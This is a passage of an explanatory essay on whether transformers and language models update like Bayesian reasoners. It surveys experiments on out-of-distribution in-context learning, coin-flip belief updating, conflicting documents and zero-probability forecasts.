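Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, tested functions much further from the training set. They trained three GPT-2 models from scratch, each on a different class of functions of 20 numbers. The classes were linear functions, weighted sums of the squared inputs, and small neural networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Each model learned new functions from its own class almost perfectly from examples.

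Each model's error on functions from another class approached that of the best fit from the class it was trained on. For instance, the model trained on linear functions did about as well on quadratic data as a linear model fitted to the same examples. Both models' errors peaked at 20 examples, as is known to happen in linear regression when there are as many examples as unknowns.

The best linear fit to this quadratic data is a flat line, because the inputs are symmetric around zero and each input has the same square as its negative. A model limited to linear functions would therefore learn nothing useful from any number of examples.

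Wang and colleagues also trained a model on all three classes together and tested it on four unfamiliar kinds of function, including cubic ones. Its error was similar to that of the best single-class model, which was always the one trained on small neural networks. The combined model behaved as if it had picked the training class that best fitted the prompt, as a Bayesian account predicts when the true function has a prior of zero.

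Models sometimes seem to do better than this, because they can learn to sort items under meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". Wang and colleagues simulated this with a task where a linear rule determined the label. A model trained with enough different labels could use labels that weren't in its training data, by copying one from a similar example in the prompt. When they replaced the linear rule with a quadratic one, the model failed even though the correct label was in the prompt, so it could learn new labels but not a new rule for assigning them.

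### Learning functions that the training prior excludes

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found that networks can also learn functions that have zero probability under the training prior (*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*). They drew a list of linear functions of eight numbers at random and trained an eight-layer GPT-2 model on those alone, with up to 16 noisy examples per prompt. The optimal Bayesian predictor for this data can only use weighted averages of the listed functions. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, instead gives the Bayesian prediction under a prior that allows every linear function.

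With up to about 64 functions on the list, the network predicted like a Bayesian who knew the list, and did badly on new functions. With longer lists, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. The researchers found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Below it, more training data per function brought the network's predictions closer to those of the Bayesian who knew the list, while above it, more data brought them closer to ridge regression. Networks above the threshold could learn functions they had never seen, but they did not reach the lowest possible training loss. If they had, they would have assigned a dogmatic zero to every function not on the list.

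Wang and colleagues object that the new functions in this experiment came from the same random source as the old ones. They trained models on up to a million linear functions, far above the threshold, and found no improvement on quadratic functions or small neural networks. The two results are compatible because training on more linear functions helped models learn other linear functions but gave them no way to represent nonlinear ones.

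Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, explain why a network might learn the general rule first and lose it later. Their data consist of short documents, each about one topic, where a topic is just a set of probabilities for $K$ words. The best predictor for a topic outside the training set, if all topics are equally likely, gives word $a$ a probability of

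$$\frac{C_a + 1}{t + K}$$

after $t$ words, where $C_a$ is the number of times the word has appeared. This is Laplace's rule for coins, extended from two outcomes to $K$. It doesn't depend on any list of topics, so it works equally well for old and new ones.

In one experiment, one-layer transformers were trained on documents with a vocabulary of 64 words. A network trained on only 32 topics did worse on new topics than it would have by giving every word the same probability. A network trained on 8,192 topics followed Laplace's rule closely on both old and new topics.

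According to their theory, the amount of data needed to learn Laplace's rule doesn't depend on the number of topics. Learning the topics takes more data when there are more of them, because $D$ topics over $K$ words involve about $D \times K$ separate probabilities. For 512 topics and 32 words, that is about 16,000 numbers, which is also the number of words in 128 documents of 128 words each. Once the training data far exceeded that amount, the networks became better at the training topics and worse at new ones.

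Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that more data will always have this effect unless something limits the network or its training. Raventós and colleagues saw no such reversal above their threshold. Limited capacity may explain this, since in their experiments larger networks needed longer lists before they generalised, and stronger weight decay lowered the threshold.

### How much of the space training must cover

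In those two experiments, the training functions were scattered over the whole space. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead left out an entire region in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* They used linear functions of ten numbers, each defined by a vector of ten weights with length 1, so every function is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. They trained ten-layer transformers only on functions within a certain angle of a fixed pole and tested them on the whole sphere, with 50 examples per prompt.

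When the training region extended less than about 120 degrees from the pole, the networks did well inside it and worse outside. Beyond about 120 degrees, they did well everywhere, including almost directly opposite the pole. The threshold was about 135 degrees with noisy data, and also in a task where the network sorted inputs into two classes. The number of layers made no difference.

A Bayesian whose prior covers only the training region can't learn a function outside it. With enough examples, it settles on the nearest function in the region. If the region ends at 120 degrees and the true function is at 175, the nearest function is 55 degrees away and has an average squared error of about 0.85. In a separate comparison of 480 networks, Goddard and colleagues counted a network as generalising outside its region only if its error was below 0.04, which is 1 percent of the maximum of 4. Networks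 trained on a wide enough region and enough different functions met this standard. Some networks trained on many functions from a narrow region did well only inside that region, and networks trained on too few functions did badly even there.

Most of a ten-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, so a region extending 120 degrees from the pole covers about 94 percent of the sphere, and one extending 135 degrees covers about 99 percent. The 120-degree threshold therefore means that complete success in the ten-dimensional tests required training on nearly all of the space. But the share covered can't be all that matters, because the threshold was also near 120 degrees in three dimensions, where it leaves out a quarter of the sphere, and networks trained out to only 45 degrees, less than 1 percent of the ten-dimensional sphere, had some success outside their region.

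Given few examples, networks trained on a narrow region of functions predicted functions inside that region better than ordinary least squares, which treats all linear functions alike. A learner whose prior excludes most possibilities needs fewer examples when the truth is among those that remain.

Every function in the main experiment was linear, so the networks had to extend a familiar rule to new weights. Goddard and colleagues cite other work in which transformers failed on linear functions whose weights were at right angles to all those in training. They don't know what prior, if any, would produce the generalisation they observed.

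### An error that more evidence does not reduce

Feder and Urbanke tested a case in which new data broke a rule that every training sequence had followed. Each of their 64 tokens stood for a pair of symbols, according to a fixed table. In training, the two symbols changed independently, each depending only on its own previous value. The researchers then scrambled the tokens so that the two symbols were no longer independent under the old table.

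A Bayesian with the training prior has no hypothesis that allows for this. It can learn how each symbol behaves on its own, but not how the two are connected, so its loss stays above the minimum by

$$H(U' \mid U) + H(V' \mid V) - H(U', V' \mid U, V)$$

bits per token, where $U$ and $V$ are the current symbols, $U'$ and $V'$ are the next ones, and $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. For one group of sequences, this formula predicted a lasting excess of 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the exact Bayesian predictor had an excess of 2.299 bits and a two-layer transformer had one of 2.309.

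The network never ruled out any of the 64 tokens, but it lacked the hypothesis that they had been scrambled. Even a tiny prior on that hypothesis would have been enough to fix this. There are about $10^{89}$ ways to scramble 64 tokens, so it takes 296 bits to pick out one. A Bayesian who gave scrambling as a whole a prior of $10^{-12}$ would need another 40 bits. The transformer's excess loss of over 2 bits per token would continue for as long as the sequence did, so the Bayesian would make up for the initial 336 bits within a few hundred tokens.

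Feder and Urbanke also trained networks on data that included scrambling, using a smaller version with 16 tokens and a new table for each sequence. Eight-layer networks learned to infer the table from the sequence. After 1,024 tokens, their excess loss was about 0.040 bits per token, compared with 0.038 for the exact Bayesian predictor and 0.124 for one that ignored the pairs.

Theorems about in-context learning usually assume that the true hypothesis is in the training set. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) splits a network's average squared error into its distance from the Bayesian prediction and the uncertainty that remains even with that prediction. It proves that uncertainty about which family a function belongs to falls exponentially toward zero as examples accumulate. But the test functions are drawn from the same mixture as the training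 functions, so the result doesn't apply to a hypothesis missing from training.

Developers can choose training data that make a network less likely to leave out hypotheses. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, show that distributions with heavier tails, in which unusual tasks are more common, help a network identify the right task when test conditions change. However, these distributions also make the network generalise less well when training data are scarce.

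### Hypotheses that a network cannot compute

A network can be unable to infer a hypothesis that was in its training data. Müller and colleagues trained their kind of transformer on coins with biases from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, then showed it only heads. A Bayesian with this prior should give heads a probability of about 0.66 after one head and 0.95 after 20. The network's prediction stayed the same however many heads it saw.

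This happens because attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input, takes a weighted average. The weights come from a softmax, so they add up to 1, and the average of 20 identical items is the same as one of them. This transformer also received no information about the order of its examples, so it had no other way to distinguish 20 heads from one. Every prompt was possible under the training data, and more training would not have helped.

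Not all transformers fail this way. Feder and Urbanke's networks read tokens in order and predict each next one, as language models do, and their predictions for coins closely matched the exact Bayesian ones. But they needed more layers for harder hypotheses. On the 16-token task with a new table for each sequence, two-layer networks had an excess loss of 0.134 to 0.143 bits per token, no better than a predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer networks did better, but they also had more training, so depth may not be the only reason.

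Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, prove that transformers can approximate the full Bayesian prediction, including its uncertainty, for a common type of regression. The network's depth and how it normalises its internal values determine whether this still works with more examples than it saw in training.

### From known sets to internet text

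These experiments show that networks can handle a hypothesis with a training prior of zero in very different ways. A network may approximate it with an average, replace it with the nearest familiar function, or learn it fully if training covered enough similar cases. The researchers could tell which had happened in each experiment because they had chosen the training set.

Nobody knows the full set of hypotheses that a model trained on the internet has seen. Large language models do well on some tasks that look new, such as identifying authors from private messages that weren't in the training data. Wang and colleagues reply that the training text may well have included other authorship problems. Without a list of what the model has seen, we can't tell whether it learned something new or used a hypothesis already covered in training.

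There may be no definite prior to find. Feder and Urbanke can calculate the ideal prediction because each of their training sequences is a fresh draw from a fixed family. They expect the comparison with Bayesian prediction to fail when training data don't have this form. Müller and colleagues add that a sample of data doesn't usually determine the prior that produced it, so two networks could fit the same training text and still differ on prompts unlike any in it.

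Language models can also work through a task in stages, which most of these small networks had no chance to do. Tong and colleagues show that a model can complete a task with a prior of zero if someone breaks it into steps that each have a positive prior, although errors add up across the steps. They assume the plan is given in advance, so their analysis doesn't address whether a model could find one itself.

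## Tests of whether pretrained models change their minds

Researchers can test a pretrained model for dogmatism by giving it evidence for a claim and tracking the probability it assigns to that claim. A dogmatic zero would stay at zero however strong the evidence was.

### How far an ideal Bayesian would move

Taking logarithms of the odds form of Bayes' rule shows how far evidence $E$ should move a reasoner on a hypothesis $H$:

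$$\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}} = \log\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

Dividing the change in a model's log odds by the log likelihood ratio gives the share of the correct update that the model made. The log likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the prior, so this share can be compared across models with different priors. Suppose the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 16 and a model goes from 20 percent to 50 percent. Its odds have risen from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of 4. Since log 4 is half of log 16, the model moved half as far as it should have. A share of zero would mean that the evidence had no effect, and a share above one would mean that the model updated too far.

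This measure needs a known likelihood ratio, so many tests use coins, but the right prediction for the next toss still depends on the prior over biases. Researchers usually compare models with Laplace's rule, which treats all biases as equally likely and gives heads a probability of 0.745 after 75 heads in 100 tosses. A Bayesian whose prior was equivalent to having already seen 50 heads and 50 tails would give 0.625. A model whose predictions move less than Laplace's rule may therefore just have a prior that favours fair coins, which is sensible for real coins.

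### Coin flips in the prompt

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested open models with up to 12 billion parameters. It took each model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails" and rescaled them to add up to 1. Across 50 wordings of a prompt such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", every model was biased towards heads.

When told how often the coin landed on heads, base models, which are trained only to predict text, gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 percent, whatever the stated figure. Instruction-trained models did somewhat better, especially when the stated figure was 0 or 100 percent.

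Showing the models actual flips worked better. Three flips in the prompt brought the predictions much closer to the true bias, but some error remained even after 100. Larger models were no better at this than smaller ones.

Gupta and colleagues also found that models gave older flips less weight. They fitted a rule that keeps running counts of heads and tails and multiplies both by a number $\gamma$ before adding each new flip. Ordinary Bayesian updating has $\gamma = 1$, but the fitted values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. For Llama-3.1-8B, $\gamma$ was 0.88, so all past flips together never count for more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, or about eight, flips. For its instruction-trained version, the limit was about two. However, the coin in this test switched from 75 to 25 percent heads halfway through, and a Bayesian who thought the coin might change would also discount older flips.

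A model can seem stubborn in one of its outputs but not in another. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the probability that a model gives to heads as the next outcome with its answer when asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses. An ideal reasoner would give the same rate both ways. Llama-3.1-8B's next-outcome probability rose by 0.74 for each unit increase in the share of heads among 64 listed flips, but by only 0.01 per unit increase in a reported rate. When asked for the expected number of heads, however, the three smallest models followed reported rates fairly closely and the listed flips only weakly. Gupta and colleagues' base models may therefore have taken in the stated bias without using it to predict the next word.

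Instruction training can also make models overreact to information they previously underreacted to. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were by a human or an AI, and told them what share of the texts came from each. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 50 to 80 percent, for example, should multiply the odds on "AI" by four for every text. The base models changed their odds too little, and most of the post-trained versions changed theirs too much.

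### Larger models that overshoot

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found both errors among instruction-trained models in *BayesBench*, a set of tests from Meta. They showed 100 coin flips to seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The coin landed heads 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. After each flip, they asked the model to predict the next one by answering A or B, and recorded the probability it gave each letter. They asked each question twice, swapping the letters the second time to cancel any preference for one of them.

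All the models usually moved their probabilities in the right direction. The smaller ones often stayed too close to one half, while the larger ones often went much closer to 0 or 1 than Laplace's rule would. Each question included the running totals of heads and tails, so the models didn't have to count.

A model that overshoots may still have an accurate belief about the coin's bias. As in Wagner and Abend's coin example, the best answer to "Predict the next flip" is always the more likely side, so such a model could give that side's letter a probability near 1. The test can't distinguish this from overconfidence.

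The number of flips per message also affected accuracy, which it wouldn't for an ideal Bayesian. The smallest Qwen model's average error was 26 percentage points when each message contained one flip and 15 when each contained ten.

Another test in *BayesBench* checks whether a change in one belief carries over to related predictions. The model sees a user's film ratings, infers which of four viewer types the user belongs to, and predicts the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type better, but Samanta and colleagues found that this didn't reliably improve their rating predictions. A model can therefore raise the probability of the right hypothesis without fully using it in related predictions.

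### How firmly a model holds an estimate

Two reasoners can give the same probability but respond very differently to new evidence. Under Laplace's rule, one head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give a prediction of 0.5. After ten more heads, the predictions rise to 0.857 and 0.596. Li and colleagues call the current prediction the belief's "content" and define its "weight" as the number of new observations it is equivalent to. A belief that no evidence can change has infinite weight.

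To measure weight, they give a model old evidence with a share $\pi$ of heads, add $m$ new flips with a share $\kappa$ of heads, and fit

$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa.$$

Here $a$ measures the influence of the old evidence and $S$ that of the new flips. The weight of the old evidence is $w = ma/S$, which equals the number of old flips for a Bayesian using Laplace's rule. If $m = 16$ new flips have half as much influence as the old evidence, then $w = 32$ flips.

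The tests covered nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Some prompts listed 64 coin flips in order, and others gave only the totals, which contain the same information about the coin's bias. The table shows how much weight five of the models gave the 64 flips on each question, measured in flips. The correct weight is always 64.

| Model | Listed, heads in 100 tosses | Totals, heads in 100 tosses | Listed, next toss | Totals, next toss |
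|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 8.7 | 27 | 25 |

The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Most of the weights were too low, so these models usually discounted old evidence too much.

One model, Llama-3.1-8B, came close to a dogmatic belief. After a source reported the coin's probability of heads, the model's expected number of heads didn't change when 16 new flips contradicted the report. But when the question was about the next toss, the model did revise its estimate, and gave the report as much weight as 54 flips. The two questions have the same answer, so a Bayesian who revised the belief under one would also revise it under the other.

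Li and colleagues think the models reread the prompt each time they answer instead of keeping a count of their evidence. Three models that reasoned in writing first, noting the old totals and adding the new flips, gave the old evidence a weight of 58 to 67. Among recent commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 had weights near 64 whether the evidence was presented as a list or as totals. GPT-6 Sol gave totals only 55 to 73 percent of the weight it gave a list.

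### Evidence about scientific hypotheses

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses real biological data. A typical hypothesis is that a certain cancer cell line needs a certain gene to grow. The model states a probability before seeing any evidence, then receives up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and states a new probability after each. These results never include the experiment that decides whether the hypothesis counts as true.

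Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 256 hypotheses in each of three areas of biology. The average probability given to the correct answer rose in all 21 combinations of model and area. The rise was too large to attribute to chance in 19 of them. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on the genes that cancer cells need.

The average movement was small. Over 16 results, Claude Opus 5's log-odds moved towards the truth by 1.39 decibels (the scale Yudkowsky uses), multiplying the odds by about 1.4. An open Qwen3 model answering without reasoning moved the most, by 4.37 decibels, or a factor of about 2.7.

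Nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for a result like these, so Igoe and colleagues checked the updates against how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. If a result doubles a model's odds for a hypothesis, hypotheses in such cases should turn out true at twice the odds of those in otherwise similar cases. By this measure, every model's updates were too large on average, and the Qwen3 model's were about eight times too large in log-odds. A model can overreact at each step and still make little progress overall because updates in opposite directions cancel. Some of the apparent overreaction is noise, since the researchers sampled each stated probability only once in this test.

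Across a larger set of hypotheses, the two commercial models gave probabilities that were too low on average and did no better overall than a constant guess of 50 percent. Their priors may have been reasonable, though, because the researchers built the set so that half the hypotheses were true, whereas cell lines in the underlying data need fewer than 10 percent of the genes tested. Telling models to start from 50 percent improved their probabilities only modestly and made them worse at separating true hypotheses from false.

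Igoe and colleagues then trained the Qwen3 model to state accurate probabilities. Its updates became nearly the right size, and it left its probability unchanged after 68 percent of results. In the drug experiments, 88 percent of results were inconclusive, so not updating was often correct.

### Documents that contradict what a model knows

Other tests give a model a document that contradicts something it learned in training. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a prompt stating that the capital of France is London. Ignoring that statement isn't dogmatic, because it is far more likely to be a mistake or a test than news that the capital has changed.

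How much models resist text that contradicts their training depends heavily on the document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier studies. In a 2021 study, researchers replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and seven models ignored the passage about 47 percent of the time. A 2024 study used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96 percent of the time. A 2022 study found that models almost stopped relying on what they had learned in training when given many supporting passages. The models' resistance was therefore limited, whereas no amount of evidence would persuade a reasoner that gave the new answer zero probability.

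Newer models also often change their answers. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions in psychology, economics and health that all five answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time. When given a realistic document supporting a wrong answer, the models chose that answer in most cases, although the GPT and Claude models kept the right one more often than the others. Only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict, and those that did were much more likely to keep the right answer.

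A Bayesian who was 99 percent sure of an answer would switch to the document's answer only if the document were at least 99 times as likely to exist if its claim was true as if it was false, and one unsourced article rarely deserves that much trust. But a model may also give the document's answer because it treats the question as being about the document, so these tests don't directly measure how it would answer in other contexts.

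### When a model writes "0 percent"

A softmax gives a positive probability to every number a model might write, including 0. Suppose a model completes "The probability is" with "0%" 9,999 times in 10,000 and with "50%" the other time. The average stated probability is 0.005 percent, but almost every user will read a forecast of zero. The average is positive only because of the rare "50%" answer, which may have nothing to do with the event's chances.

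Language models do state probabilities of zero. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) gave language models psychology experiments that compare people's final judgments with those Bayes' rule implies from their own priors and likelihoods. In one experiment, 99.0 percent of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6 percent of Claude's were infinite, which is possible only if the evidence has a probability of zero under one of the hypotheses.

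Under Bayes' rule, a positive prior combined with an infinite likelihood ratio gives complete certainty. But only 75.4 percent of GPT-4o's final probabilities were 95 percent or higher. If the likelihood ratios and final probabilities come from the same responses, at least 23.6 percent of those responses combined an infinite ratio with a final probability below 95 percent. So the zeros GPT-4o wrote didn't always constrain its later answers the way a zero in Bayes' rule would.

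Language models' forecasts near 0 and 100 percent are often wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 events from the prediction market Kalshi, all from after the models' training. When the models were more than 90 percent confident, they were wrong 15 to 32 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 36 events a probability below 10 percent, averaging 5.4 percent, and seven of them happened. Nel doesn't count forecasts of exactly 0 or 100 percent separately, so these figures show only that forecasts near those values are too extreme.

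Models also underestimate how high outcomes can go. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asked models for a value that the outcome should exceed at most 25 percent of the time. In a simulated strategy game, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' values 55.8 percent of the time on average. For historical US measles data, the rate was 82.3 percent at 20 weeks ahead.

*Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes forecasting agents that were too cautious rather than overconfident, including one based on Claude Opus 4.6.

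The Brier score, the usual scoring method, does little to discourage forecasts of zero. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 0 scores 1 and a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.98. For an event with a true probability of $q$, forecasting zero instead of $q$ worsens the expected score by only $q^2$, or one millionth when $q$ is one in a thousand. Igoe and colleagues used the Brier score as their training reward, so their model received almost no penalty for forecasting zero for a rare event. A logarithmic score would give a forecast of zero an infinite penalty whenever the event happened, as cross-entropy does for tokens.

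A stated probability of zero has log-odds of minus infinity, so Igoe and colleagues treat anything below 0.1 percent as 0.1 percent when they calculate the size of an update. This keeps the results finite, but a model that moves from 0 to 10 percent gets the same update size as one that moves from 0.1 to 10 percent.

### Familiar hypotheses and limited evidence

All these tests use familiar kinds of hypotheses. Training text often discusses biased coins and genes that affect cancer, so a model could respond well to evidence about them and still be unable to learn a new kind of pattern. Feder and Urbanke's small networks predicted familiar sequences almost perfectly but never recovered when scrambled tokens broke a rule that all their training data had followed.

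The tests of scientific evidence also name the hypothesis in the prompt. The food inspector had trouble because nobody had mentioned contaminated test strips. A model might give the right probability to that explanation once someone suggested it, yet never consider it when shown only the five positive results.

Learning to make updates of the right size doesn't supply missing knowledge either. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on the third, it kept 58 to 86 percent of the improvement in how well its probabilities matched actual frequencies, but almost none of the improvement in telling likely hypotheses from unlikely ones.

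The amount of evidence limits what a test can detect. A hundred flips of a coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time supply about 19 bits of evidence against a fair coin, enough to overcome a prior of roughly one in 480,000. The test could not distinguish a model with a smaller prior from one with a prior of zero. The biology tests are even weaker, since Claude Opus 5 moved an average of 1.39 decibels per 16 results and overcoming a prior of one in a million takes 60 decibels.

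Coarse answer scales can also hide changes in a model's probability estimates. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) has models rate how likely events are on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 10. A model whose estimate rose from one in a million to one in a thousand would probably answer 1 both times.

Averages can also hide isolated zeros. If a model gave an immovable zero to one true hypothesis in a hundred, its average probability for the correct answer would still rise by nearly as much as it would without those zeros.

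An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that a model lacks a hypothesis. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on models' internal states, and they classified negated statements as true or false almost perfectly, even for base models that gave poor answers. Post-training improved those answers, so the models already had the information but had not been using it.
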